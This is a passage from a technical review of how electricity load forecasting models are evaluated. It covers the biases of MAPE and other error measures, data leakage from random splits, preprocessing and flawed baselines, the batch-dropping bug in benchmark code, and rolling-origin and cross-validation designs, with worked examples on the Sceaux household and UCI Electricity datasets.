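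The ranking of the two networks depends on the shape of the load distribution. If the low load has probability 0.6 instead of 0.4, the mean is 1.1 kW and the median is 0.5 kW. The network trained on squared error again has a MAPE of 90%, but the one trained on absolute error has a MAPE of only 30%. Household load tends to have this second shape, with many quiet hours and a few busy ones, so the network trained on absolute error will usually have the lower MAPE. A comparison by MAPE is therefore fair only if all the models were trained with the same loss function.

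Hewamalage and colleagues describe a similar mistake with MAE in papers whose authors trained their own model on absolute error and all its rivals on squared error. They also cite evidence that the problem may be small. Koutsandreas and colleagues found that the same methods come out best on many measures when the sample is large, and that training on one measure and testing on another made little difference. This is plausible for a large grid, because its load in a given hour has a narrow and fairly symmetric distribution, so the mean and median are close. The finding is less reassuring for a single house, because the mean and median of its load can be far apart.

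### Relative and absolute gaps

An author can report a drop in MAPE from 5% to 4% as an improvement of one percentage point or of 20%. Both are correct, but a drop from 50% to 40% is also a 20% improvement, so readers need both MAPE values to judge what a relative improvement means.

Reporting MSE instead of RMSE makes relative gains look larger, and roughly doubles small ones. A 20% reduction in MSE is only an 11% reduction in RMSE, since $\sqrt{0.8}\approx 0.89$.

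### Averaging over clients or pooling them

UCI Electricity has hundreds of clients, so an author who reports one figure must combine their errors. One way is to compute WAPE for each client and average the results. Another is to pool the data, dividing the total error of all clients by their total load. *Phorecaster365* (2026), on pharmaceutical sales, points out that these are different statistics: the average describes a typical series, and the pooled figure describes total error relative to total volume. They can also produce different winners. In this invented example, a small client uses 20 kW on average and a large one 2,000 kW:

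| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| MAE, small client | 2 kW | 4 kW |
| MAE, large client | 300 kW | 250 kW |
| Average of the two WAPEs | 12.5% | 16.3% |
| Pooled WAPE | 15.0% | 12.6% |

Model A has the lower average error, but model B has the lower pooled error because the small client has little effect on the pooled figure. Armstrong and Collopy noted in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* (1992) that series with large numbers might dominate a comparison.

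The average is more suitable if each client will use its own forecast, for instance to run a battery. Pooling suits a company that pays for every kilowatt-hour of error. Neither figure gives the error of a forecast of the clients' combined load.

### Errors on normalised data

Papers on long-term forecasting usually report errors without any physical unit. *FreqLite* (2026) describes the standard procedure. For each column $c$ of the dataset, the author takes the mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $s_c$ of the training data and replaces every value by

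$$z=\frac{y-\mu_c}{s_c}.$$

The model's MSE and MAE then come from these normalised values. An error of $e$ kilowatts becomes $e/s_c$, a number of standard deviations.

*Dualformer* (2026) has a normalised MSE of 0.158 on UCI Electricity, averaged over four horizons, against 0.161 for its closest rivals, PatchTST and iTransformer. The square roots are 0.397 and 0.401. For a client whose load has a standard deviation of 100 kW, typical errors of that size would be 39.7 and 40.1 kW. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto ask what has truly improved when a model reduces MSE by 0.003. In this example, the typical error would fall by about 0.4 kW, or 1%.

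A reader can't convert a normalised MAE of 0.249 to kW without the errors and standard deviations of the individual clients. *SPLICE* (2026), which fills gaps in load records, reports errors in both normalised and original units. It scales each series to between 0 and 1, so multiplying the normalised RMSE by the difference between the highest and lowest load gives the error in the original units. For three of the Portuguese clients, these errors are 1.5, 3.9 and 18.6 kWh.

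Normalisation can also change the ranking, because the standard procedure divides each client's errors by a different constant. *Learning the Context of Errors* (2026) notes that dividing all errors by one constant leaves relative gaps unchanged. Suppose the two clients in the table above have standard deviations of 10 and 1,000 kW. Model A then has the lower normalised MAE (0.25 against 0.325 for model B), although its average error in kilowatts is larger (151 against 127 kW).

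Other papers use RSE, Lai and colleagues' ratio of the RMSE to that of always predicting the overall mean. *SpikeLite* (2026) reports RSE on Electricity under one protocol and normalised MSE under another. The two metrics can give very different impressions because the overall mean in RSE covers all clients, large and small. Suppose one client has a mean load of 10 kW with a standard deviation of 1 kW, and another has a mean of 1,000 kW with a standard deviation of 100 kW. Forecasting each client's own average for every hour gives an RSE of 0.14, which looks excellent, but a normalised MSE of 1, which is poor.

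Percentage errors make little sense on normalised data, because zero then means average load, not zero load. *From Dense to Sparse* (2025) nevertheless computes a percentage-type error on normalised household data, dividing the total absolute error by the sum of the absolute values of the forecasts and actual loads. Suppose a house's load has a mean and a standard deviation of 1 kW, and the forecast is 1.2 kW when the actual load is 1.1 kW. The error is 4% when computed in kilowatts, but 33% after normalisation, when the two values become 0.2 and 0.1.

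### Alternatives to MAPE

Four measures avoid dividing by the load of a single hour:

- MAE, in kilowatts.
- $\text{WAPE}=\sum|y_i-\hat y_i|\,/\sum y_i$, which equals the MAE divided by the mean load in the test period.
- $\text{MASE}=\text{MAE}\,\Big/\,\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-m}|$, the mean absolute scaled error. The denominator is the average error, over the $T$ hours of training data, of repeating the load from $m$ hours earlier.
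- $\text{Skill}=1-E_{\text{model}}/E_{\text{reference}}$, where $E$ is the MAE or another error on the test period and the reference is usually a simple forecast.

The two-hour example at the start of the section has an MAE of 0.4 kW and a WAPE of 25%. If repeating the previous week's load missed by 0.5 kW on average in training, the MASE is 0.8. If it also missed by 0.5 kW in the test, the skill score is 20%.

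For one house and one test period, all four measures rank the models in the same order, provided that the skill score uses MAE. Each is the same MAE on a different scale, so reporting all four for the Sceaux house adds nothing. The choice matters when comparing or averaging results from several loads. MAE is hard to interpret there because an error of 15 kW is small for a factory but very large for a flat. WAPE solves this by dividing MAE by the mean load in the test period, but the same error in kilowatts then gives a higher WAPE in a mild month than in a cold one. The low-voltage study avoids this by dividing each feeder's MAE by the feeder's average load over the last year of training data.

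Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, introduced the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) and proposed it as the standard measure. Of the measures they tried on three example series, only MASE never became infinite or undefined. Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, supports their proposal because MASE meets the assumptions of the standard test for equal accuracy, while various other measures do not.

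The original MASE uses $m=1$, which for hourly data means repeating the previous hour's value. A model that forecasts a whole day ahead doesn't have the previous hour's value for most of the hours it forecasts, so a MASE above 1 doesn't necessarily mean the model is poor. *Error measures* cites competitive methods with MASE values from 1.38 on monthly data to 2.28 on yearly data. For hourly load, $m=24$ or $m=168$ gives a more natural scale, and a paper has to state which it used. MASE can also mislead if the load changes greatly between training and test, for instance after a household buys an electric car, because the denominator is computed from the old load.

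The skill score depends heavily on the reference, as ChandraMohan's two baselines for Tetouan showed. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, adds that the score is biased in small samples. For two equally good forecasts with independent, normally distributed errors, the expected skill in terms of MSE is

$$1-\frac{N}{N-2}$$

for $N$ forecasts, although the true value is zero. That is −25% for ten forecasts and −2% for a hundred. The plain difference between the two errors has no such bias.

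None of the four fully solves the problem of low forecasts. The median minimizes MAE, WAPE and MASE, but for a mostly quiet house it may be too low to show any peak. An author can reveal this by also reporting RMSE and the mean of $\hat y-y$, which is negative when forecasts are too low on average.

### Where MAPE works well

MAPE is easy to understand. Readers who know nothing about a grid can interpret an average error of 3%, but they need to know the size of the load to interpret an MAE of 400 MW. Gneiting summarises three surveys of businesses between 1995 and 2007, in which 44% to 52% of respondents used percentage errors. *Short-Term Electricity Demand Forecasting for New England* (2026) uses MAPE partly because it helps communicate with non-specialists, and notes that demand on a whole grid is never zero. De Myttenaere and colleagues observe that people often use MAPE for quantities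 that stay far above zero, and give an electricity forecasting contest as an example.

The bias towards low forecasts also becomes very small for large loads. Suppose the uncertainty about the load in a given hour follows a lognormal distribution, a common skewed shape for positive quantities, with a standard deviation equal to a fraction $c$ of its mean. By the $1/y$ rule, the forecast with the lowest expected MAPE is then

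$$\text{mean}\times(1+c^2)^{-3/2}.$$

On Sevlian and Rajagopal's curve, $c$ is 60% for one home and 6.7% for a thousand. With these values, the forecast that minimises MAPE is 37% below the mean for the single home and 0.7% below it for the thousand. For a whole grid, the choice between mean and median and the choice of training loss both have little effect on MAPE.

Even for grid-level demand, MAPE gives less weight to the same error at the evening peak than at night. An error of 1,000 MW counts as 1% when demand is 100,000 MW and as 2% when it is 50,000 MW, but operators usually have the least spare capacity at the peak. Authors can address this by also reporting the MAE in megawatts for the peak hours.

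## The test period, data leakage and rolling-origin evaluation

The ranking of load forecasting models also depends on which months the test covers and whether any information from those months was used to build the models. The usual test is less thorough than it looks, because the thousands of forecast origins it scores all fall within the same few months.

### Why one test period is a small sample

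An 80/20 split of the Sceaux record gives a test period from 11 February to 26 November 2010. Suppose model A's MAE is 0.02 kW lower than model B's on warm days (March to October) and 0.05 kW higher on cold days (November to February). The test period contains 245 warm days and 43 complete cold days, so A's overall MAE is lower by about 0.010 kW. Over a full year, which has 120 cold days, B's would be lower by 0.003 kW.

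UCI Electricity has a similar problem. *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada, 2026) gives the standard split of the hourly version as 70% training, 10% validation and 20% test. Training therefore ends in early February 2014, validation runs to late May, and the test covers the rest of the year. Researchers choose their settings using data from late winter and spring, then test them on summer, autumn and December. The test period includes the August holidays and Christmas but not January or Easter.

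In a single house, one change, such as a new heater or a grown child moving out, can affect the load as much as the season does, and the effect lasts for the rest of the record. A test period that starts just after the change favours whichever model adapts fastest.

Tashman's 2000 review of forecast testing deals with both problems. As Hewamalage and colleagues summarise it, a good test has enough forecasts at every distance from the origin, and its errors do not depend on one phase of the business cycle. A test with thousands of origins in one summer may still have too few distinct forecasts, because most of them repeat one another.

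The size of this effect follows from a standard formula. If $n$ values have equal variance, and values $k$ places apart have correlation $\rho_k$, their mean is about as precise as the mean of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+2\sum_{k\ge 1}\rho_k}$$

independent values. Test windows usually start one hour apart, so windows $k$ hours apart share $H-k$ of their $H$ target hours. Assume that a model misses a given hour by the same amount from every origin, and that its errors in different hours are independent. The average errors of the two windows then have correlation $\rho_k = 1-k/H$, the sum is $(H-1)/2$, and

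$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{H}.$$

The standard UCI Electricity test period is 5,260 hours long. At a forecast horizon of 96 hours, it yields 5,165 overlapping windows, equivalent to about 54 independent ones. At 720 hours, it yields 4,541, equivalent to about six.

Even these numbers are too high, because errors persist from one day to the next. During a cold spell, a model without temperature data may forecast too low for a week. Suppose the daily gap in error between two models on the Sceaux house has a correlation of 0.5 with the next day's gap, 0.25 with the day after, and so on. The 288 complete test days are then equivalent to $n(1-0.5)/(1+0.5) = 96$ independent days. With a correlation of 0.8, they are equivalent to 32.

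Clients share weather and holidays, so each added client provides less evidence than an independent one would. If the gaps of any two clients have correlation $r$, then $N$ clients are equivalent to $N/(1+(N-1)r)$ independent ones. For the 321 clients and an assumed $r$ of 0.2, that is about five.

Overlapping windows also weight dates unequally. At a horizon of 720, an hour in the middle of the UCI Electricity test period appears in 720 windows, but the last hour of the year appears in one. Each hour of Christmas Day 2014 appears in 145 to 168 windows, so the holiday has less than a quarter of the weight of an ordinary day in September.

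An effective sample size describes only how precisely the test measures the accuracy gap between models in the months it covers. More windows from the same summer cannot show how accurate the models would be in January.

### Random splits of overlapping windows

Leakage gives a model information that it would not have at the forecast origin. Pretrained models can get such information from their pretraining data, and *fev-bench* (2025) distinguishes exposure to a benchmark's training part from exposure to its test part. For models trained from scratch, the most direct source of leakage is a random split.

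In *Small Sample Building Energy Consumption Prediction Using Contrastive Transformer Networks* (2023), Ji, Cao and Li forecast the daily air-conditioning load of an exhibition centre in Hangzhou, China. They cut the record into 3,515 overlapping examples, each with seven days of input and the next day as the target. They then randomly assigned 2,109 examples to training, 703 to validation and 703 to testing.

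If a test example's target is a Tuesday, the examples for Monday and Wednesday each share six of its seven input days. With 60% of examples in training, there is an 84% chance that at least one of these two is in the training set. Tuesday's load is also an input in the next seven examples, and the chance that none of them is in the training set is $0.4^7$, or less than 0.2%. The network is therefore interpolating within a week that it has largely seen, whereas a building manager forecasting Tuesday's load on Monday evening has no data from Wednesday.

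The leak helps some models more than others. One baseline repeats the last known value, so it learns nothing from the training examples and gains nothing from the split. Its RMSE was 2,537 kWh, against 2,117 kWh for the proposed network. Part of that 17% difference may come from the split, but how much is unknown because all the results use the same random split.

Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, measured a related leak. They trained an LSTM on four years of daily temperatures, forming the input-target examples either before dividing the data or afterwards, within each part. Forming them first typically changed the RMSE by less than 5% when the data were cut once in time, but lowered it by up to 20.5% (from 2.89 to 2.30 degrees) when each of ten consecutive blocks served once as the test set.

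The number of borders between training and test data helps explain the difference. A single cut creates one border, while ten blocks create 18 over the ten rounds. The two procedures also train and test on slightly different examples, so leakage may not account for all of the 20.5%.

For load, leakage from a single cut affects more test examples as the forecast horizon grows. The PJM comparison of ARIMA with three networks formed its examples before splitting the data but kept them in time order. Its targets cover 24 hours, so only the 23 test examples nearest the cut, out of several thousand, share target hours with training examples. With 720-hour targets on UCI Electricity, the same procedure would affect 719 of the 4,541 test windows, or 16%. Dropping every training example whose target extends past the cut removes this overlap.

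### Preprocessing with later data

Researchers often preprocess the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied research, counts this as leakage if the test data influence how gaps are filled or values are rescaled.

Rescaling usually does the least harm. Scaling a series to between 0 and 1 uses its lowest and highest values, so information about the future can leak only through those two numbers. If the highest load falls in the test period, the scaled training data never reach 1, which shows that a higher peak is coming but not when. Calculating both numbers from the training data alone prevents this. The standard long-term forecasting procedure scales with the mean and standard deviation instead, and also calculates them from the training data.

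Decomposition can leak far more. Many papers split a load series into slow and fast components and forecast each one separately. The decomposition methods generally compute the component at hour $t$ from hours before and after $t$. *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* (2025) proves this for one such method, the empirical wavelet transform. If an author decomposes the whole series once, the input at each origin already reflects the values the model has to forecast.

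Hewamalage and colleagues showed the effect on a simulated random walk, a series in which every step is pure chance. No method can be expected to beat a forecast that repeats the last value. They decomposed the series, forecast the components separately, and tested from 50 origins with 20 steps each:

| Method | RMSE |
|---|---|
| Repeating the last value | 3.46 |
| Decomposing only the data up to each origin | 5.65 |
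| Decomposing the whole series once | 3.12 |

With leakage, a method whose error was 63% higher than the simple forecast's appeared to beat it. An author can check for leakage by running the complete procedure on several simulated random walks. If it consistently beats the last-value forecast, some step is using future data.

The tourist-arrivals paper avoids the leak by repeating the decomposition at every origin, using only the data available at that point. It also derives the scaling, the network's weights and its settings from the training data alone.

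Gap-filling can leak in the same way. Suppose a meter records 1.0 kW at 22:00 and 3.0 kW at 02:00, with nothing in between. Linear interpolation gives 1.5 kW at 23:00 and 2.0 kW at midnight. A model that forecasts from midnight then receives inputs calculated from the 02:00 reading, which was not yet available. Ji and colleagues replaced zero readings with the mean of nearby normal readings, using a window of 14, before they formed their examples. If a replaced value becomes a target, it may be partly an average of the model's own inputs.

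Filling a gap with the last valid reading, or with the reading from a day or week earlier, uses only past data. The filled hours can serve as inputs but should not count in the test error, since there is no measured load to compare the forecast with.

### Choosing settings on the test period

An author who tries 20 settings and reports the one with the lowest test error benefits from chance even if all 20 are equally good. If chance moves each test error independently, with a standard deviation of 1%, the lowest of the 20 will on average be 1.9% below their common mean. A difference of that size could decide the ranking on UCI Electricity, where only about 5% separated Brigato and colleagues' four models. An author also benefits from chance by stopping training when the test error is lowest.

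The usual remedy is nested selection, which chooses the settings by comparing them within the training data. The simplest version uses a separate validation period before the test period.

A whole field can also adapt to one test period. Researchers build on the ideas that lowered the error on the last 20% of UCI Electricity in earlier papers, so later models fit that half-year better even if no one tunes a model on the test data. Only testing on a different year or dataset protects against this.

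### A seasonal copy that uses future values

A baseline can leak too. For a period of $m$ hours, many programs write the seasonal naive forecast as

$$\hat y_{t+h}=y_{t+h-m}.$$

With $m=24$ this works for the next 24 hours. For hour 25, however, it gives $y_{t+1}$, which lies after the forecast origin. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Retrieval Help Time-Series Forecasting?*, point out that at a horizon of 336 hours, 93% of the outputs are copies of future true values (312 of 336). The correct version repeats the last complete period that was known at the origin:

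$$\hat y_{t+h}=y_{t-m+1+((h-1)\bmod m)}.$$

On ETTh2, one of the transformer-temperature sets, the faulty formula made the copy's MSE 15% lower than that of the trained networks Cakiroglu and colleagues used for comparison. With the correct formula, it was 6% higher. They found the mistake in their own work when they used validation data to select the period. For every smooth series, the selected period was 2, which under the faulty formula copies the true value from two steps before the target.

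The copy can make a good new model look useless if the baseline uses it, or a poor new model look excellent if the new model uses it, for instance as an extra input.

### The missing last batch

Programs feed test windows to a network in batches, typically of 32 or more. If the number of windows is not a multiple of the batch size, the last batch is incomplete. Informer's code sets `drop_last` to true for the test data, which discards that batch without warning. Many later models inherited the setting.

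The number of test windows left out depends on the batch size. At a horizon of 720 hours, a four-month ETTh1 test has 2,161 windows. Batches of 32 leave out 17 of them (0.8%), and batches of 128 leave out 113 (5.2%). The same trained model can therefore have different reported errors at different batch sizes.

On UCI Electricity, using a batch size of 32 leaves out 29 of the 4,541 windows at this horizon. If the windows are in time order, the test omits the last 29 hours of 2014, including all of New Year's Eve. The effect on the average will usually be tiny, but papers in this field often claim improvements of less than 1%.

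Ait Yahia and colleagues checked the official code of sixteen models in September 2026:

| Test setting | Official code |
|---|---|
| Keeps the last batch | DLinear, FITS, SparseTSF, CycleNet, TQNet, TimeBase, PhaseFormer, SegRNN, SOFTS |
| Sets the option, but uses batches of one window and loses nothing | S-Mamba |
| Drops the last batch | FreTS, Amplifier, PITS, TimeKAN, xPatch |
| Drops the last batch, in code older than the first report of the fault | RLinear |

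The Time-Series-Library, a common collection of reference models, also keeps the last batch. xPatch drops it deliberately so that its results can be compared with older published baselines, and its documentation points to separate results that include it. That is reasonable, but the numbers computed without the last batch do not belong in a table with corrected ones. SparseTSF's paper gives results from before and after the correction. An author who copies a competing model's error figures from an earlier paper needs to know whether the last batch was dropped when they were computed.

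### Rolling-origin evaluation step by step

A test that scores a window from every hour already moves the forecast origin. What it usually lacks is a period long enough to cover all seasons, and any retraining along the way. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) lists the main choices in a rolling-origin design as the size of the test set, the horizon, the step between origins, and whether the training window grows or keeps a fixed length. With retraining and a possible delay in the data, the full procedure is:

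1. Choose the first origin $t_1$, late enough that the earlier data include every season at least once.
2. Choose the horizon $H$, the step $s$ between origins, the number of origins between retrainings, and the gap $g$ between the last available reading and the first hour to forecast.
3. Select the training window. An expanding window runs from the start of the record to the origin, and a sliding window contains only the most recent stretch, for example two years.
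4. Using this window alone, fill gaps, compute scaling constants and train the model. Choose settings on the latest part of the window, or on data from before the first origin.
5. Forecast the hours from $t+g+1$ to $t+g+H$, and save each forecast with its origin, target hour and actual load.
6. Move the origin forward by $s$. If retraining is due, return to step 3. Otherwise keep the trained model and give it the new readings as input.
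7. Stop when the next forecast would extend past the end of the record, then average the errors over all origins and over each month separately.

Actual loads from one test day become training data for later forecasts. That is not leakage, because a company would also have those readings by then.

An expanding window suits short records, where every month of data is valuable. A sliding window drops the oldest data, which may help after a household's or factory's habits have changed. Hewamalage and colleagues note that classical models such as ARIMA are usually fully refitted at each origin, while machine-learning models more often receive new inputs and are retrained only occasionally. A classical model may therefore have more recent training data than the machine-learning model it is compared with. If a company would refit both once a month, the test should do the same.

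The gap in step 2 represents the delay before data arrive. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a model that uses whole-day statistics, so it cannot run before midnight, although the people who need its forecasts leave at five. If tomorrow's forecast must be ready at 17:00, the inputs must end by 17:00, and the test needs a gap of at least seven hours. No gap is needed when readings arrive immediately and every training target ends at or before the origin.

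The step between origins also affects what the test measures. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) uses 48 weekly origins over 359 days, with 30-day forecasts for 38 houses. Its code checks that all models have forecasts for the same houses, origins and days. Successive forecasts share 23 of their 30 days, so the 48 origins cover only about twelve separate months. All the origins fall on a Sunday, so the reported next-day error is for Mondays only.

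### A twelve-month schedule for the Sceaux house

The last 365 complete days of the Sceaux record run from 26 November 2009 to 25 November 2010. With an origin at each midnight, a horizon of 24 hours and a step of 24 hours, every hour of that year has exactly one forecast. Retraining once a month, on the 26th, gives 12 fits:

| Fit | Date of training | Complete days of earlier data | Days forecast |
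|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 November 2009 | 1,075 | 30 |
| 2 | 26 December 2009 | 1,105 | 31 |
| 3 | 26 January 2010 | 1,136 | 31 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 12 | 26 October 2010 | 1,409 | 31 |

Together the 12 fits produce 365 forecasts covering 8,760 hours, minus any hours when the meter recorded nothing. Researchers can choose settings using the year before the first origin, 26 November 2008 to 25 November 2009, and keep them fixed for all 12 fits. That validation year includes every season, unlike the few months in a 10% validation share.

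Compared with the 80/20 split, this schedule adds a complete winter to the test period. The first fits have slightly less training data than the single split's 1,153 days, and the last ones have considerably more. The schedule requires 12 fits for each model and seed instead of one.

The results table should show the monthly errors next to the annual average. The average alone would hide a case where one model is slightly more accurate in eleven months but much less accurate in August, perhaps because the household was away on summer holiday.

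The schedule still has two limits. First, each season appears only once, so the results cannot separate the effect of winter from the effect of that particular winter. A two-year test would include each season twice, but it would need 24 fits and leave slightly less than two years of training data for the first fit. Second, every forecast starts at midnight, so the load between 19:00 and 20:00 is always 20 hours ahead. The results therefore cannot show whether evening errors are large because evenings are hard to predict or because they are far from the origin. Moving the origin forward 25 hours at a time would start forecasts at every hour of the day, but the test would no longer match a service that issues its forecasts at midnight.

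The same schedule works for UCI Electricity, with 2014 as the test year and the earlier years for training and validation.

### How often a different design changes the winner

There is little direct evidence for electricity load. Hasanov, Wolter and Glende (2022), in *Time Series Data Splitting for Short-Term Load Forecasting*, compared a single split with a variant of time-series cross-validation for linear regression and an ensemble of decision trees. The variant improved the accuracy of the model that had overfitted and slightly worsened that of the other, but one comparison of two models cannot show how often such opposite shifts change which model is more accurate.

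The larger studies concern PM10, a measure of fine particles in the air. Like load, it depends on weather and human activity. *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026) examined one station in Elche, Spain. On a single split, XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, was more accurate at all seven horizons than repeating the last value. Under rolling-origin evaluation, it was less accurate at every horizon than SARIMA, an ARIMA model with seasonal terms.

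Because one station could be an exception, Monahan and da Silva (2026) compared three models at 425 European and 365 American stations in *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*. Switching from a single split to rolling-origin evaluation changed which model performed best at 35.3% of the European stations and 31.5% of the American ones.

They also measured how much the ranking changes when the evaluation design stays the same. For the single split they shifted the end of the training data, and for rolling-origin evaluation they shifted the retraining dates. In both cases they scored the same days before and after the shift. These shifts changed the winner at no more than 4.9% of the European stations. Switching designs had a much larger effect. They tested two obvious explanations for it, unequal test sets and older training data, and neither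 appeared to be the main cause.

With nine models instead of three, the winner changed at 60.2% of the European stations. Nine candidates often include several with nearly equal errors, and choosing the wrong one of these barely reduces accuracy. The count of changed winners doesn't measure how much accuracy a user would lose. The percentages may also be different for load, which has stronger daily and weekly patterns than PM10. Still, the studies show that a model that wins on a single split can easily lose under another reasonable design.

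### The debate over cross-validation

Ordinary cross-validation shuffles the examples, divides them into groups and uses each group once as the test set and the others for training. Every example is used for testing, which is attractive when the record is short. But most models then train on data from after their test examples.

Bergmeir and co-authors have argued that this is sometimes harmless. If a model predicts each value from recent past values and has captured all the dependence between them, its error in one hour contains no information about its error in another. Later training examples then help the model to estimate its parameters but do not reveal the test values. In simulations by Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo, with 1,000 series of 200 values from each of three processes, cross-validation estimated the error more accurately than a single test at the end of the series, provided the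 model had the right form.

The argument holds only for a stationary series, one whose statistical behaviour does not change over time. Hewamalage and colleagues add that authors should test whether a model's errors are correlated with one another. If they are, the model has missed some of the dependence in the series, and cross-validation will underestimate its future error. Random splits are generally unsuitable for models that carry an internal state along the series, such as recurrent networks.

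In *A Comparative Study of Performance Estimation Methods for Time Series Forecasting*, Cerqueira, Torgo and colleagues objected that these simulations favoured cross-validation, because it averaged several tests while the alternative used only one, and because most of the series were artificial and stationary. They compared four kinds of cross-validation with six kinds of forward testing on three types of simulated series and 53 real ones. For each series, they used every method to estimate a model's error from the first 70% of the data, and measured the actual error on the last 30%.

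Cross-validation estimated error about as well as forward testing on the simulated series, while forward testing ranked better on the real series, though not by a statistically significant margin. Testing in several randomly placed periods also tended to rank above a single final test on the real data, again without significance. In the median case, ordinary cross-validation underestimated the error of all three learning methods, most of all for a decision tree. Moving the origin one observation at a time and retraining each time did not give clearly better estimates than designs that needed less computation, which supports retraining monthly rather than daily for the Sceaux house.

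These results are relevant but limited evidence about load. The 53 series include electricity use at a hospital and total demand in Australia, but each of those records covers less than three months. They contain daily and weekly patterns but not the change from winter to summer, which is most likely to make a random split and a forward test disagree on annual load.

Hewamalage and colleagues also criticise a 2020 follow-up study in which Cerqueira and co-authors again favoured forward testing for changing series. Its models could not handle trends or shifts, so they forecast poorly whichever design selected them. Removing a predictable trend or seasonal pattern first may leave a stationary series, for which cross-validation can be valid.

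Uncorrelated errors are hard to achieve for hourly load. A model without temperature data will make similar errors throughout a cold week. Even a perfect model's day-ahead errors are correlated, since one unexpected event affects several hours. Blocked cross-validation reduces the problem by keeping each test block continuous, and a variant also removes the training data on both sides of the block. With a 168-hour lookback window and a 24-hour horizon, removing eight days on each side ensures that no training example shares an hour with the test block. For a record of only a few months, this uses the data better than a single test on the final two weeks.

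### Splitting by series as well as by time

UCI Electricity can also be split by client, because one model can train on hundreds of clients. In *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting*, Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque (2026) compared the usual split by time with six designs that also separate the series, so that a model trains on the past of some series and forecasts the future of others. On 11 datasets, they used each design to select the network with the lowest estimated error from ten types. One dataset was the 321-client version of UCI Electricity, averaged to daily values, with a 14-day horizon.

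In the main experiment, 30% of the series were absent from the training data and appeared only in the final test, as new customers would. The time split gave the most accurate estimates of future error, which were off by 0.109 MASE on average, against 0.120 to 0.141 for the other designs. But the networks selected with it were worse, with an average MASE of 0.883, against 0.857 to 0.877 for the designs that separated the series. When all the series were available for training, the time split gave both the most accurate error estimates and the best choice of network, with a selected MASE of 0.849.

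Much of the time split's disadvantage with new series comes from a single dataset, Weather, where its choice had a MASE of 1.115 and the other designs' choices were all below 0.98. Weather accounts for about 70% of the difference in average MASE between the time split and the simplest series-wise design, a single random division of the series. The time split also had the worst average rank, which one dataset cannot explain.

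On UCI Electricity the pattern was reversed. Choosing a model with the time split gave the best result when some clients were new (0.577 against at least 0.591), but a middling one when all were known (0.594, in a range from 0.583 to 0.598). These differences are small and come from three seeds, so they are weak evidence for either design on load data. It is still plausible that, in general, a test should withhold clients if the model will forecast for clients absent from its training data.

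The suitable design therefore depends on the forecast that the test is meant to represent:

| Intended use | Design that should estimate future error well |
|---|---|
| Known clients, with regular retraining | Rolling origin over at least a year, with the same retraining interval |
| Known clients, with a model trained once and left running | One fit tested over the following year, ideally repeated from several training dates |
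| New clients | Withhold some clients entirely and test on their later months |
| A short, stable record and a model based on recent values | Blocked cross-validation, with data removed around each test block |

A single split can also estimate the average error well if its test period is long, covers all seasons and resembles the future. But none of these designs can account for a sudden change only after the record ends. If the Sceaux household had bought an electric car in December 2010, all of them would have underestimated the error.

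## Forecast horizon and data resolution

A rolling-origin schedule sets when forecasts start. The measured gap between two models also depends on how far ahead the forecasts reach and how much time each value covers. Papers usually give the horizon as a number of steps, and the length of a step depends on the data. One step is one minute in the original Sceaux file, but it can be an hour, a day or a week after the readings are averaged.

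The standard horizons therefore cover very different lengths of time:

| Dataset | One step | 96 steps | 720 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather (21 weather measurements) | 10 minutes | 16 hours | 5 days |
| ETTm1, ETTm2 | 15 minutes | 1 day | 7.5 days |
| ETTh1, ETTh2, UCI Electricity (hourly) | 1 hour | 4 days | 30 days |
| Exchange rates | 1 day | 96 days | 720 days |

An average MSE "at 96 steps" over these datasets combines forecasts for later today with forecasts for a date three months away.

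One-step-ahead errors are not comparable across resolutions. A house's load in the next minute is usually close to the last reading, so a forecast that repeats that reading is hard to beat. A one-step forecast of weekly data predicts the average of 10,080 minutes, in which most of the sudden changes cancel out. An error of 0.2 kW might be poor for one task and good for the other.

### Why averaging lowers the error

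Suppose a house draws 0.3 kW for an hour, plus another 3 kW for ten minutes when an appliance runs at an unpredictable moment. The average load for the hour is 0.8 kW. Model A forecasts 0.3 kW for every minute, and model B forecasts 0.8 kW:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| MAE over the 60 minutes | 0.50 kW | 0.83 kW |
| Error of the hourly average | 0.50 kW | 0 kW |

Going from minutes to hours cuts model B's error to zero and reverses the ranking, although neither forecast has changed.

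Averaging can never raise the MAE. If $e_1,\dots,e_m$ are the errors of $m$ successive readings, then

$$\left|\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m e_j\right|\;\le\;\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m|e_j|,$$

because positive and negative errors cancel on the left but not on the right. The same holds for MSE. How far the error falls depends on how long each mistake lasts. If the errors in 60 successive minutes were independent and zero on average, the RMSE of the hourly average would be 13% of the RMSE for single minutes. If each error had a correlation of 0.9 with the next, 0.81 with the one after, and so on, it would be 52%. This is the same effect that makes a hundred houses easier to predict than one, with minutes in place of houses.

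A lower error on daily than on hourly data does not show that a model forecasts daily values especially well. To compare an hourly model with a daily one, researchers can average the hourly forecasts into days and score both models on the daily values. Coarser data also leave fewer values to test on. The last 20% of the Sceaux record contains about 6,900 hours but only 41 weeks.

### Recursive and direct forecasting

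A model can produce a 24-hour forecast in two main ways. In recursive forecasting, it predicts one step and then uses that prediction as input for the next:

$$\hat y_{t+1}=g(y_t,y_{t-1},\dots),\qquad \hat y_{t+2}=g(\hat y_{t+1},y_t,\dots),\qquad\dots$$

In direct forecasting, the model computes all 24 hours at once from measured values.

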